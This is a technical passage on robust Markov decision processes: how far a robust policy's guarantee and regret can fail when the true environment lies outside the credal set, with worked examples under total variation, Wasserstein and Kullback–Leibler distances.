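L must also hold for every state and action, including those that look harmless inside the set. Suppose that C is the interval from 0 to 0.05 and that a "turbo" setting yields a reward of 1.5 per step. It never collapses while θ is at most 0.05, but beyond that its collapse probability rises by 0.2 for each 0.01 increase in θ. Its robust value is 15, so the robust policy uses it rather than an ordinary setting that yields 1 per step and collapses with probability θ. If θ is really 0.06, turbo collapses with probability 0.2 per step and its value is only 5.36. Computing L from the ordinary setting alone would give L = 1 and a maximum expected loss of 1.35, but the correct L is 20 and the actual loss is 9.64. Maximin choice doesn't prevent this because it ignores what happens outside the set. Rules that favour policies with low sensitivity try to correct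 this. Data gathered under conditions inside the set may also be of little help in estimating L, which has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

Finally, some parameter value has to describe the true environment. If a machine's collapse probability rises with age from 0.04 to 0.06, no constant θ is correct and d(θ*, C) is undefined. One can instead measure the distance between transition probabilities. After any history, the total variation distance between the true next-state distribution and that of the model with θ = 0.05 is at most 0.01. The bound holds with 0.01 in place of Lδ, because the simulation lemma still applies when whole histories are treated as states.

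### Continue or take the safe option

A decision-maker can run a process that pays 1 per step and collapses with probability θ after each step into a permanent state that pays nothing. The alternative is a safe option worth 6.8. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever is worth

1/(1 − 0.9(1 − θ)) = 1/(0.1 + 0.9θ).

The credal set is C = [0, 0.05]. Within it, the value of continuing is lowest at θ = 0.05, where it is 6.897. This is greater than 6.8, so the robust policy continues, which guarantees a value of at least 6.897 for every θ in C.

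Now let the true θ be 0.06. The realised value is 6.494, a shortfall of 0.403. The safe option would have yielded 6.8, so the regret is 0.306. Changing θ moves an equal amount of probability between "still running" and "collapsed", so L = 1. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is B(δ) = 0.90, a little over twice the actual shortfall.

The linear bound is loose here because the set already includes some risk of collapse. In the true environment the process makes 6.494 discounted visits to the running state, and each visit has an extra 0.01 chance of losing a future worth 6.897. The shortfall is therefore 0.9 × 6.494 × 0.01 × 6.897 = 0.403. The linear bound replaces both 6.494 and 6.897 with 10, the value of a process that never collapses. If C had contained only θ = 0 and the true value had been 0.01, the shortfall at the same distance would have been 0.826.

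In the next table, the true environment lies further outside the credal set, and the safe option is still worth 6.8. The last column gives a bound on regret, derived in the next part.

| True θ | δ | Realised value | Shortfall | B(δ) | Regret | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 | 0.002 | 6.812 | 0.085 | 0.18 | 0 | 4.86 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 6.494 | 0.403 | 0.90 | 0.306 | 6.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 5.814 | 1.083 | 2.70 | 0.986 | 9.90 |
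| 0.15 | 0.10 | 4.255 | 2.641 | 9.00 | 2.545 | 22.50 |

In the first row the guarantee already fails, but continuing is still the right choice, so there is no regret. Regret begins only when θ passes 0.0523, where continuing is worth exactly 6.8. In the last row B(δ) exceeds the guarantee of 6.897, so the bound is uninformative, although the policy still earns 4.255.

A decision-maker can also start from an acceptable shortfall and find the values of θ for which the policy stays within it. If the acceptable shortfall is 0.5, solving B(δ) = 0.5 gives δ = 0.0056, so the bound guarantees the policy for any θ up to 0.0556. The exact formula allows θ up to 0.0626. The exact figure is easy to compute in this example, but in a model with thousands of states and a dozen parameters, the bound may be the only figure available.

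### Regret also depends on the width of the set

If the value of the safe option rises to 6.9, it beats the worst case of continuing, so the robust policy takes it. If the true θ is 0, continuing would have yielded 10, so the regret is 3.1. This regret occurs even though the true θ is in the set and δ = 0, so no bound on regret can depend on δ alone.

What is missing is the width of the set. Let D be the diameter of C, the largest distance between any two of its members, and let π* be the best policy for the true environment. Three inequalities connect what the robust policy earns to what π* would have earned:

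V(π_C, θ*) ≥ V_C − B(δ),

V_C ≥ min over θ in C of V(π*, θ),

min over θ in C of V(π*, θ) ≥ V(π*, θ*) − B(δ + D).

The top line is the bound for the robust policy. The middle line holds because π_C has the best worst case of all policies, and π* is one of the policies it had to beat. For the bottom line, consider the member of C at which π* does worst. It lies within D of the nearest member θ′, which lies δ from the truth, so it is at most δ + D from the truth, and the simulation lemma applies to π*. Since B is linear, B(δ + D) = B(δ) + B(D), and chaining the inequalities gives

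regret ≤ 2B(δ) + B(D).

One B(δ) covers the possibility that the robust policy does worse in the true environment than at the nearest model, and the other covers the possibility that π* does better. Both can happen at once. Suppose the set contains a single model, in which machines A and B each collapse with probability 0.05, and the decision-maker picks A. If the true probabilities are 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, a parameter error of 0.01, then A earns 0.403 less than in the model and B would have earned 0.456 more. The regret is the sum of the two, 0.859, which is about twice A's shortfall.

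The term B(D) accounts for the loss from caution, and it remains when δ = 0. For the set from 0 to 0.05, D = 0.05 and B(D) = 4.5, while the regret is 3.1. Replacing B with Lobel and Parr's expression lowers the bound to 3.103. A safe option worth just over 6.897 would produce almost exactly that regret, so the width term cannot be reduced further without further assumptions.

Earlier work contains the two halves of this bound. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) bounds the regret of planning with a single wrong model by 2γR_max‖e‖/(1 − γ)², where ‖e‖ is the largest ℓ1 error and rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Converted to R and τ, that bound is 2B(δ), the case D = 0.

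Neufeld and Sester (2023) treat the case δ = 0 in *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*. Their set is a ball of radius ε around an estimated model, in a distance that also counts how far probability has to move, and they assume that the ball contains the true environment. The best value attainable in the true environment then exceeds the robust value by at most a constant times 2ε, the diameter of the ball. If the true environment is at the centre, the bound is half as large, because the bottom inequality in the derivation above needs only the distance from the true environment to the farthest member of the set. That distance is ε from the centre and 2ε from the boundary.

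Maximin choice has no better regret bound here than planning with a single estimate. If the credal set is a ball of radius ρ around the estimate and the truth lies δ outside it, the estimate is off by up to ρ + δ, so planning with it alone has regret of at most 2B(ρ + δ). The robust policy's regret is at most 2B(δ) + B(2ρ), which is the same number. The advantage of the robust policy is a more reliable value guarantee. In the example with the safe option at 6.8, planning with the midpoint estimate θ = 0.025 also leads to continuing, but with a predicted value of 8.163. If the truth is θ = 0.06, that prediction is too high by 1.67, while the robust guarantee is too high by 0.403.

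The table shows that the bound on regret is often far too large. In the second row, the bound is 6.30 and the regret is 0.306. Most of the excess comes from the 4.5 added for the width of the set. The width has no effect there because the best policy at θ = 0.06 is the safe option, whose value is 6.8 whatever θ is. The width enters the derivation only through π*, so the bound needs to include only uncertainty about the states and actions that π* uses. If the decision-maker could also run an untested machine whose collapse probability is anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the diameter of the set would rise to 0.5 and B(D) to 45, even though no policy can earn more than 10. But if continuing with the old machine is best, the relevant width is still 0.05.

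*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Petrik and colleagues, 2015) makes this precise for sets that contain the true environment. It replaces the largest error with an average over the states that the optimal policy visits. It derives the bound as above, by comparing the robust policy's worst case with that of the truly optimal policy. However, nobody can tell which states the optimal policy visits without knowing the true environment.

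### When the set itself moves

Two analysts with slightly different data or confidence levels will get slightly different credal sets. The Hausdorff distance h measures this difference as the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For example, the intervals [0, 0.05] and [0, 0.06] have h = 0.01, because 0.06 is 0.01 away from the shorter interval and every other point is closer.

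If two sets C and C′ are at Hausdorff distance h, their robust values differ by at most B(h). For any policy, some member of C lies within h of the member of C′ where the policy does worst, and the policy earns at most B(h) more there. Its worst case over C is therefore at most B(h) above its worst case over C′. Because this holds for every policy, it also holds for the best worst cases, which are the robust values. Swapping the two sets gives the other direction. *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (2022) uses the same argument to prove a lemma that the maxima of a Lipschitz function over two sets differ by at most its Lipschitz constant times the Hausdorff distance between the sets.

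If both sets contain a single model, h is the distance between the two models, and their optimal values differ by at most B(h). *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* (Shao, Gupta and Haskell, 2022) derives a constant of this kind for a wider class of problems, where the parameter may also change the costs, the available actions and the decision-maker's attitude to risk. The wider result holds only if the product of two smoothness factors, each at least 1, is below 1/γ. At γ = 0.9, the product must therefore lie between 1 and about 1.11. B(h) needs no such condition, because it does not assume that nearby states behave alike.

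The robust policy, unlike the robust value, can change abruptly. Let C = [0, u] in the example with the safe option at 6.8. At u = 0.0522, the worst case of continuing is 6.804, so the robust policy continues. At u = 0.0523, that worst case is just under 6.8, so the robust policy takes the safe option. The robust value falls by 0.004, within the limit B(0.0001) = 0.009. But the realised value drops from 10 to 6.8 if the true θ is 0, and rises from 6.494 to 6.8 if the true θ is 0.06.

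The same contrast appears in other kinds of robust optimisation. Chan and Mar (2015), in *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization*, study linear problems with uncertain constraints and prove that the optimal value is Lipschitz in the Hausdorff distance between uncertainty sets. They assume that some solution satisfies every possible constraint with room to spare, since otherwise a slightly larger set could leave no solution. Their result for the optimal solutions is weaker. As one set approaches another, any limit of the optimal solutions is optimal for the limiting problem, but that problem may also have optimal solutions that the earlier ones don't approach. Moresco, Righi and Pesenti (2026), in *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets*, give a similar result for financial risk under small changes in the random factors. The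 optimal values converge, and the optimal actions are sure to converge if the limiting problem has only one.

Chan and Mar also show that the set of solutions within a fixed margin of the optimum does change at a bounded rate. In the example, a decision-maker who lists every policy within 0.01 of the robust value will list both options at u = 0.0522 and at u = 0.0523. Publishing this list would warn users that the recommendation depends on the fourth decimal place of u.

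These jumps don't affect the bound for the robust policy. The bound applies to whichever policy the decision-maker computed from C, even if a slightly different set would have produced another policy.

### Choosing the nearest model state by state

When the credal set is defined directly on transition probabilities rather than through a parameter, the natural distance between two models is the total variation distance between their next-state distributions, maximized over all states and actions. L is then 1. Finding the nearest member could still be hard, since a model of a large system contains thousands of distributions.

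The nearest model is easy to find in a rectangular set. For each state and action, we choose the allowed distribution nearest the true one. The set contains every combination of allowed distributions, so it contains the model built from these choices, and no other member is nearer the true model. The distance δ is the largest of the distances between the chosen and true distributions. We can therefore check a rectangular set against the true model, or a suspected one, one state and action at a time.

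Without rectangularity, the local distances can badly understate how far the true model is from the set. In the van example, every model in the set has two jam probabilities that each lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and sum to 0.4. If both are actually 0.3, each is within its own range, so both local distances are 0. But the nearest model in the set has both at 0.2, so the true model is at distance 0.1. The guarantee was 0.4 expected jams per trip, but the true expected number is 0.6.

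The lever example is worse if both levers are broken. Each lever's behaviour, taken alone, exactly matches one of the two models in the set, but neither model has both levers failing, so the truth is at the largest possible distance, 1. The policy that was supposed to earn at least 4.29 earns nothing. The set is rectangular in the weaker sense that only whole states vary independently, so the search for a nearest model has to treat both levers together.

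Shared parameters usually cause this kind of link. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) consider a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the rover's position and on each channel's reliability, which is the same everywhere. Using a separate interval for each position would allow models in which a channel's reliability varies with position. Schnitzer et al. therefore keep a region of plausible reliabilities, then enlarge the resulting set of models just enough to make planning tractable.

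The Hausdorff result implies that such an enlargement lowers the robust value by at most B(h) if every model in the enlarged set lies within h of the original set. For the van, the rectangular enlargement adds models up to 0.1 away, and the guarantee worsens by 0.1 jams for each bridge.

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) need such a bound in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* because their learner cannot compute the correct set. It knows the shape of the uncertainty around a simulator's transition probabilities but not the probabilities themselves, so it plans with a proxy set that may include vectors with negative entries, which are not probabilities. Let β be the largest ℓ1 distance from any point of the proxy to the correct set, over all states and actions. The learner's worst-case costs then converge to values that differ from the correct ones by at most γβ/(1 − γ(1 + β)) times the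 largest cost. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, β = 0.02 gives 22 per cent. The result requires γ(1 + β) < 1, so at this discount factor it does not apply once β reaches 0.111.

### Computing L for a parametric family

Total variation distance is half the ℓ1 distance. If the transition probabilities are smooth functions of a single parameter, L is therefore half the sum of their absolute rates of change, maximised over states, actions and parameter values:

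L = max over s, a and θ of ½ Σ |∂P_θ(s′|s, a)/∂θ|,

where the sum runs over next states s′. In the example of continuing, the probability of collapse rises at rate 1 and the probability of still running falls at rate 1, so L = ½(1 + 1) = 1.

With several parameters, we have to choose how δ measures the distance between two parameter vectors. In the rover example, the probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the channel reliabilities and v₁ and v₂ are known numbers for each position. At the most exposed position, v₁ and v₂ might be 0.3 and 0.6. If δ is the larger of the two absolute errors in reliability, then L = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. When both reliabilities are 0.02 lower than at the nearest member of the set, the arrival probability is lower by 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. If δ is instead the sum of the absolute errors, L falls to 0.6, but δ rises to 0.04 and the bound on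 the change becomes 0.024. Neither bound accounts for the partial cancellation of errors in opposite directions.

Changing the parameter's units moves L and δ in opposite directions. If the earlier machine's temperature is in Celsius, switching to Fahrenheit raises δ from 3 to 5.4 and lowers L from 0.02 to 0.011, but their product stays at 0.06. A small δ is therefore uninformative without L in the same units.

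L can also vary widely across the parameter space. Suppose a signal must pass through ten relays, each of which works with probability θ, so that it arrives with probability θ¹⁰. The rate of change is 10θ⁹, which reaches 10 at θ = 1, so L = 10 is valid for every θ. But the proof compares only θ′ with θ*, so L needs to hold only on the line between them. If C = [0.9, 0.95] and the truth is 0.88, the rate on that line is highest at 0.9, where it is 3.87. This bounds the change in the arrival probability by 3.87 × 0.02 = 0.077, compared with 0.2 for L = 10. The actual change is 0.070.

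## How the choice of distance changes the bound

In the proof of the simulation lemma, a transition error matters only through the change it causes in the expected value of the next state. If that change is at most m for every state and action, and the rewards are correct, a policy's values in the two environments differ by at most γm/(1 − γ). Computing m requires the true transition probabilities, so in practice one bounds it by a distance between distributions multiplied by some property of the value function V. For total variation, that property is the range of V, which is finite whenever the rewards are bounded. Other distances use other properties of V, and a model that is close to the truth under one distance can be far from it under another.

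*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) gives its bounds both with m, because it is tighter, and with a distance, because it is easier to interpret. The two can differ a lot. Dann and colleagues describe an environment where a television shows static in the background. A model without the static predicts the next image badly, but m is 0 if the static doesn't affect any reward.

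### Models a millimetre apart

At every step, a spring pulls a cart on a track halfway back to a marked spot. The reward is 1 minus the cart's distance from the spot in metres, and the cart never strays more than a metre, so R = 1. In the model, a cart that starts at the spot stays there and earns a total discounted reward of 10 at γ = 0.9. In the true environment, the track tilts slightly, so the cart moves an extra millimetre at every step. It settles two millimetres from the spot, and the total discounted reward falls by 0.016.

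Total variation gives a useless bound here. Both environments are deterministic, so each next-state distribution puts all its probability on one point, and the two points differ. So τ = 1, and even Lobel and Parr's tight bound allows a loss of 9 out of 10. Kara and Yüksel (2020) point out in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* that this happens with the deterministic models of classical robust control whenever the predicted next state is even slightly wrong.

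The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the probability has to move. If one distribution is a pile of earth to be reshaped into the other, moving an amount of probability a over a distance d takes a·d units of work, and the Wasserstein distance W is the least total work needed. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions its nickname, the "Earth Mover's distance". Formally, W(P, Q) is the smallest possible average distance between a state drawn from P and a state drawn from Q, over all ways of drawing the two jointly.

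The table compares three pairs of distributions for the cart's next position. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined later in this section.

| Model | Truth | Total variation | Wasserstein | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surely at 0 m | surely at 0.001 m | 1 | 0.001 m | infinite |
| at 1 m with probability 0.40, otherwise at 0 m | at 1 m with probability 0.37, otherwise at 0 m | 0.03 | 0.03 m | 0.0019 |
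| surely at 0 m | at 1,000 m with probability 0.0001, otherwise at 0 m | 0.0001 | 0.1 m | infinite |

Switching from total variation to Wasserstein distance reverses the order of the first and third rows, so neither measure is stricter in general. If no two states are more than D apart, the Wasserstein distance W is at most D times the total variation distance τ. No such bound holds in the other direction unless distinct states are also at least some minimum distance apart.

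Suppose that V changes by at most Λ per unit of distance between states. Moving probability a over a distance d then changes the expected value by at most Λad, so m is at most Λw, where w is the largest Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions over all states and actions. The gap in value is therefore at most

γΛw/(1 − γ).

This bound uses the slope Λ in place of the range R/(1 − γ) in the total variation bound. For the cart, Λ is 1.82, as the next part shows, and w is 0.001. The bound is therefore 0.9 × 1.82 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.016, which exactly equals the loss.

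### How steep the value function can be

Λ can be infinite even when rewards vary smoothly with the state, because a small difference in the current state can grow over time. Let L_r be the most that the reward for any given action changes per unit of distance between states. Let K be the corresponding maximum for the next-state distribution, with its change measured in Wasserstein distance.

With one step left, the value changes by at most L_r per unit of distance. With two steps left, consider two states at distance d, and take the same action in both. The immediate rewards differ by at most L_r d. The next-state distributions are at most Kd apart, so the expected values of the last step differ by at most L_r Kd, which discounting reduces to γKL_r d. The slope is thus at most L_r(1 + γK). Each further step adds another power of γK, and with no final step

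Λ ≤ L_r(1 + γK + γ²K² + …) = L_r/(1 − γK), provided that γK < 1.

Choosing the best action in each state does not make the value steeper, because an agent in the worse of two neighbouring states can always copy the action that is best in the other. For the cart, L_r = 1 and K = 0.5, so Λ = 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82.

The condition γK < 1 requires discounting to shrink future rewards faster than small differences between states grow. At γ = 0.9 it allows K up to 1.11, and at γ = 0.99 only up to 1.01. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the same condition for environments that change over time, and *Finite Reliability Representations* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) uses it where the state is a belief about something hidden. The condition is unnecessary when there is a fixed number of undiscounted steps. For that case, *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement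 Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) gives the constant as L_r(1 + K + K² + …), with one term for each remaining step. This sum is finite but can be very large. At K = 1.2, it is about 26L_r for ten steps and 45,500L_r for fifty.

If γK exceeds 1, a tiny model error can lose a large part of the value. Suppose that a position between 0 and 1 doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and that the reward equals the position. Then K = 2 and γK = 1.8. If the only model in the credal set adds a push of 0.001 at every step, a process that starts at 0 reaches 1 after ten steps, and the guarantee is 3.93. The true environment has no push, so the process stays at 0 and earns nothing. Its Wasserstein distance from the model is only 0.001. The push would have to be roughly a hundred times smaller to halve the loss.

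K comes from comparing two states in the same environment, while L, the constant in B(δ), comes from comparing two environments at the same state. If the unknown parameter is the tilt of the cart's track, K is 0.5 but no finite L exists, because even the slightest change of tilt raises τ from 0 to 1. L can be replaced by an upper bound M on how far the next state moves per unit change in the parameter, and w is then at most Mδ.

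### A Wasserstein ball around an estimate

The bound by Neufeld and Sester on the cost of caution, mentioned earlier, uses the Wasserstein distance. For each state and action, their ball contains all next-state distributions within ε of the estimated one. The reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, and it is Lipschitz in all three together with constant L_r. The set of actions is closed and bounded, the estimate varies continuously with state and action, and rewards are bounded (or, if they are not, the estimate and the discount factor meet stricter conditions). Finally, the truth lies in the ball and has a constant K below 1/γ. The best value attainable in the true environment then exceeds the robust value by at most

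2L_r ε(1 + γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

The 2ε is again the diameter of the ball. The factor 1 + γ appears because the next state now affects the current reward as well as later ones. With such rewards, the slope of the value function is at most L_r(1 + K)/(1 − γK). Moving the next state by one unit changes the current reward by up to L_r and the discounted value of later rewards by up to γ times that slope, which add up to L_r(1 + γ)/(1 − γK). The constant K in the theorem covers changes of action as well as state, although the derivation only compares states under the same action. The dimension of the state space does not appear in the bound.

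Neufeld and Sester test the bound on a betting game. At each step a player tosses ten fair coins, having first bet that the number of heads will be higher or lower than last time, or not bet at all. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a tie pays nothing. The discount factor is 0.45. The next toss does not depend on the last, so K = 0, and L_r = 1. The estimate is correct, which removes the factor 2, and the bound becomes 1.45ε/0.55, or about 2.64ε. Their plot sets this line against the gap between the ordinary and the robust value, which they compute with a learning algorithm for several radii and for starts from zero to five heads. (The other starts mirror these.)

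For very small ε, one can also calculate the gap by hand by finding the most damaging way to move a little probability. The gap is about 1.59ε after a toss with no heads and 0.80ε after one with five, so the bound is 1.7 to 3.3 times the gap. The gap is smaller after five heads because the player does best not to bet, so a shift in the coins can hurt only later bets.

Total variation would give a tighter bound than Wasserstein distance in this game. If each coin really lands heads with probability 0.51, the expected number of heads rises by 0.1, which is also the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The Wasserstein bound on the change in value is then 0.26. The total variation distance is 0.025, and with a reward range of 2 the linear bound is 0.16. States in this game are whole numbers, so any probability that moves must move by at least 1, and the total variation distance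 τ can never exceed the Wasserstein distance W. Wasserstein distance has the advantage in state spaces where probability can move by much less than 1.

### Widening the ball to reach the truth

If the truth lies outside the ball, at distance ε + δ from the estimate, a planner who suspects this can widen the radius to ε + δ. The wider ball contains the truth, so Neufeld and Sester's theorem applies with ε + δ in place of ε.

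The wider ball also has a lower guarantee, but the drop is bounded. Mixing any distribution in the wider ball with the estimate, in the right proportion, gives a distribution in the smaller ball that is within δ of the original. If the estimate itself has a constant K below 1/γ, the robust value therefore falls by at most L_r δ(1 + γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)). When rewards depend only on the current state and action, the factor 1 + γ becomes γ. For a ball around the model of the cart, an extra millimetre of radius lowers the guarantee by at most 0.016.

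Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, prove a result of this kind for systems that move continuously, and let the centre of the ball shift as well as the radius. That matters when new data change the estimate. The robust value changes by at most

L_w L_c/(ρ(ρ − L_F)) × (change in radius + distance between the centres).

Here ρ is the discount rate, L_c is the slope of the running cost, and L_w is the sensitivity of the system's velocity to the disturbance. L_F is the most the velocity changes per unit of distance between states. The result requires ρ > L_F, which is the continuous-time counterpart of γK < 1. The two factors in the denominator correspond to 1 − γ and 1 − γK.

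One of the paper's examples has a simple exact solution. A controller steers a point towards 0 at a speed of at most 1, against a disturbance with an estimated average of 0. Planning for a ball of radius θ below 1 is the same as planning with a top speed of 1 − θ. With the cost function x²/(1 + x²) and ρ = 1, the cost of starting at x = 1 is 0.165 for θ = 0 and 0.178 for θ = 0.1. The formula's upper bound on this increase is 0.065.

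### Policies that switch abruptly

If a planner keeps the old policy instead of replanning, the bound γΛw/(1 − γ) must use a slope for that policy's value. The derivation of Λ does not provide one, because it compares neighbouring states under the same action, and a fixed policy can choose different actions in neighbouring states. For example, a policy that brakes at 4.999 metres and accelerates at 5.001 may have a value that jumps between those points, even if the optimal value is smooth.

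Kara and Yüksel construct a case in which this makes the policy much worse than optimal. The state is a number between 0 and 2. In the true environment, every action leads to state 1. In the model, a controller that starts at 0 and always takes action 1 goes to 1 − 1/n and stays there. Other actions in the model lead to 1 or 1 + 1/n, so the model's next state is always within 1/n of the true one. Actions 0 and 1 cost the amount by which the state exceeds 1, and action 2 costs 3. Staying at 1 − 1/n costs nothing, so it is optimal in the model. The controller never reaches state 1 in the model, so the policy remains optimal there whatever it prescribes for that state, and Kara and Yüksel have it prescribe action 2. In the true environment, the state is 1 from the first step onwards. At γ = 0.9 the policy costs 27, while the best policy costs nothing. Increasing n brings the model arbitrarily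 close to the true environment, but the cost stays at 27.

One repair is to require a policy that is optimal in the model from every starting state, including states it would not visit under the model. Such a policy would never choose action 2 in state 1. Another is to limit how much the policy's action can change between nearby states. Suppose that the action changes by at most L_π per unit of distance between states, and the next-state distribution by at most K_a per unit of action. Moving the state by one unit then shifts the next-state distribution by up to K directly and by up to L_π K_a through the action, so the condition γK < 1 becomes γ(K + L_π K_a) < 1. A policy that reacts strongly to small changes in the state can violate this condition even when K is small.

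For a robust policy on a Wasserstein ball, the first repair is enough. Let v(s) be the robust value from state s, and suppose that the policy picks a robustly optimal action in every state. Since the ball restricts each state and action separately, v satisfies a Bellman equation with the worst next-state distribution in the ball. Replacing that distribution by the member nearest the truth can only raise the right-hand side. Moving on from there to the true distribution, which is δ away, changes the expected value of v by at most Λδ. With rewards that depend only on the current state and action, the largest shortfall S over all states then satisfies

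S ≤ γΛδ + γS, so S ≤ γΛδ/(1 − γ).

Only v has to be smooth, and γK < 1 for the estimate is enough to ensure this. The policy may switch abruptly, and the true environment need not be smooth. For a non-rectangular set, the Bellman equation for v generally fails, so one has to check the slope of the policy's own value instead.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the square root

Statisticians often measure how far a distribution P is from a model Q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

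D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)),

which is the average log-likelihood lost by predicting with Q when P is true. Pinsker's inequality connects it to total variation: τ ≤ √(D/2). If the divergence is at most D for every state and action, the linear bound becomes γR√(D/2)/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a divergence of 0.0002 allows a loss of 0.90, and doubling the divergence adds only 0.37. Halving the permitted loss requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The square root comes from the divergence itself, not from slack in Pinsker's inequality. If a probability p is off by a small amount x, the divergence is about x²/(2p(1 − p)), while the loss is proportional to x, so no bound of the form "constant times D" can hold near zero. Dann and colleagues note that, as a result, a learning method that controls value through the divergence improves only with the fourth root of the number of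 rounds, whereas a direct approach could achieve the square root.

Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound when the probabilities are far from one half. In the earlier choice between continuing and a safe option, the nearest model had a collapse probability of 0.05, and the true probability was 0.06. The KL divergence is 0.00099, which gives a bound of 2.0 on the shortfall. Using the total variation distance τ = 0.01 directly gives a bound of 0.90. The actual shortfall was 0.403.

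The divergence can also be infinite for models that are nearly identical. If a model gives collapse zero probability and the true probability is 0.0001, then P(s)/Q(s) has a zero in the denominator and D(P‖Q) is infinite, although the bound B(δ) on the loss is only 0.009. So a ball of all P with D(P‖Q) below some finite radius, however large, excludes every environment that gives positive probability to an outcome the estimate Q rules out. Swapping the arguments gives a divergence of 0.0001 here, but for the two point masses a millimetre apart the divergence is infinite in both orders.

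Widening the ball is also awkward because divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose three coins have heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The divergence of the second from the first is 0.020, and that of the third from the second is 0.022. These sum to 0.042, but a ball around the first coin needs a radius of 0.082 to include the third. A planner who increases the radius by the true environment's divergence from the original ball may therefore still exclude that environment.

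### Which kinds of convergence are enough

Sometimes we know that a sequence of models approaches the truth but can't put a number on the distance. Kara and Yüksel study when the loss then goes to zero. They consider three kinds of convergence. Weak convergence requires the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the next state to converge. Setwise convergence requires this for every bounded function that has an expected value. Convergence in total variation also requires the expected values to converge at a common rate for all functions with the same bound. Wasserstein convergence implies weak convergence, and the two are equivalent on a closed and bounded state space.

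The table gives their results for controllers that observe the state exactly. The positive results assume bounded, continuous costs, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously in the matching sense.

| How the models approach the truth | Do optimal values converge? | Does the loss from using the model's optimal policy vanish? |
|---|---|---|
| weakly, for each state and action separately | not always | not always |
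| weakly, also when states and actions converge along with the models | yes | yes, if the policy is optimal from every start |
| setwise, for each state and action separately | not always | not always |
| setwise, also when actions converge along with the models | yes | yes, if the policy is optimal from every start |
| in total variation, for each state and action separately | not always | not always |
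| in total variation, also when actions converge along with the models | yes | yes |

A guessing game shows why weak convergence at each state is not enough. The state lies between −1 and 1, the controller guesses −1 or 1, and the cost is the squared difference between guess and state. In the true environment, the state jumps from −1 or 1 to either of those points with equal probability, and from anywhere else it goes to 0 and stays there. Starting from either point, the controller sees the state and always guesses right, so the optimal cost is 0. In the model, the jumps land at −1 + 1/n or 1 − 1/n instead. The state then moves to 0, where either guess costs 1 at every step. At γ = 0.9 the optimal cost in the model is above 8.1 for every n. The true environment has no finite K because the state goes to 0 from points arbitrarily close to −1 or 1, but not from −1 or 1 themselves.

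The total variation case fails for a different reason. In Kara and Yüksel's example, an action u between 0 and 1 leads to a state drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1. The interval starts at uⁿ in the nth model, and at 0 in the true environment unless u = 1, when it starts at 1. For any fixed u, the model converges to the true environment as n grows, but for every n some action just below 1 shifts the interval by 0.37, which is the best shift for their cost function. At γ = 0.9, the optimal cost in the models approaches 11, but in the true environment it is 14.2. The distance in B(δ) excludes such cases because it is a maximum over all actions.

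With finitely many states and actions, none of these distinctions matters, and convergence at each state and action is enough. If the controller sees the state only through Gaussian measurement noise, for example, the result in the second row of the table holds without its condition on the policy. Neighbouring states then produce almost the same measurements, so even a policy that switches abruptly takes each action with almost the same probability in neighbouring states.

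## Long horizons and sharper constants

As γ approaches 1, values grow like 1/(1 − γ), so the loss bounds grow partly because of scale. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns a value into a reward per step. On that scale, the linear bound is γLδR/(1 − γ), which still grows without limit, while Lobel and Parr's tight bound approaches R, the whole reward range. In the limit, the natural criterion is the long-run average reward. Engineers use it for queues, inventories and communication networks, which run for so long that there is no obvious discount factor.

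### An arbitrarily small error with the largest possible loss

Suppose the process gives a reward of 1 per step until it collapses permanently, and C contains only θ = 0. The robust average reward is 1. If the true θ is any δ above 0, the process eventually collapses, after 1/δ steps on average. The total reward before collapse is finite, so the long-run average is 0. The loss is therefore 1 whether δ is 0.1 or one in a billion, and no bound that shrinks to zero with δ can hold, Lipschitz or otherwise.

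With discounting, the process earns (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γδ) per step. For δ = 0.0001 this is 0.999 at γ = 0.9, 0.91 at γ = 0.999 and 0.09 at γ = 0.99999. At any fixed γ the loss goes to zero as δ does, but it is small only when δ is small compared with 1 − γ.

Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the reverse example. A state with no reward leads with probability ε per step to a permanent state with reward 1 per step. The average reward is 1 for every positive ε and 0 at ε = 0, so a guarantee can also be much too low when the true environment lies just outside the credal set. In both cases, an arbitrarily small probability changes which states the process keeps returning to.

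If C were the interval from 0 to 0.05, the worst-case average reward within C would be 0, and the robust policy would take any safe option with a positive average reward. The danger comes from sets that rule out an irreversible transition completely. If C contains only θ = 0 and a safe option gives a reward of 0.99 per step, the robust policy rejects that option, and its regret is 0.99 for any positive θ.

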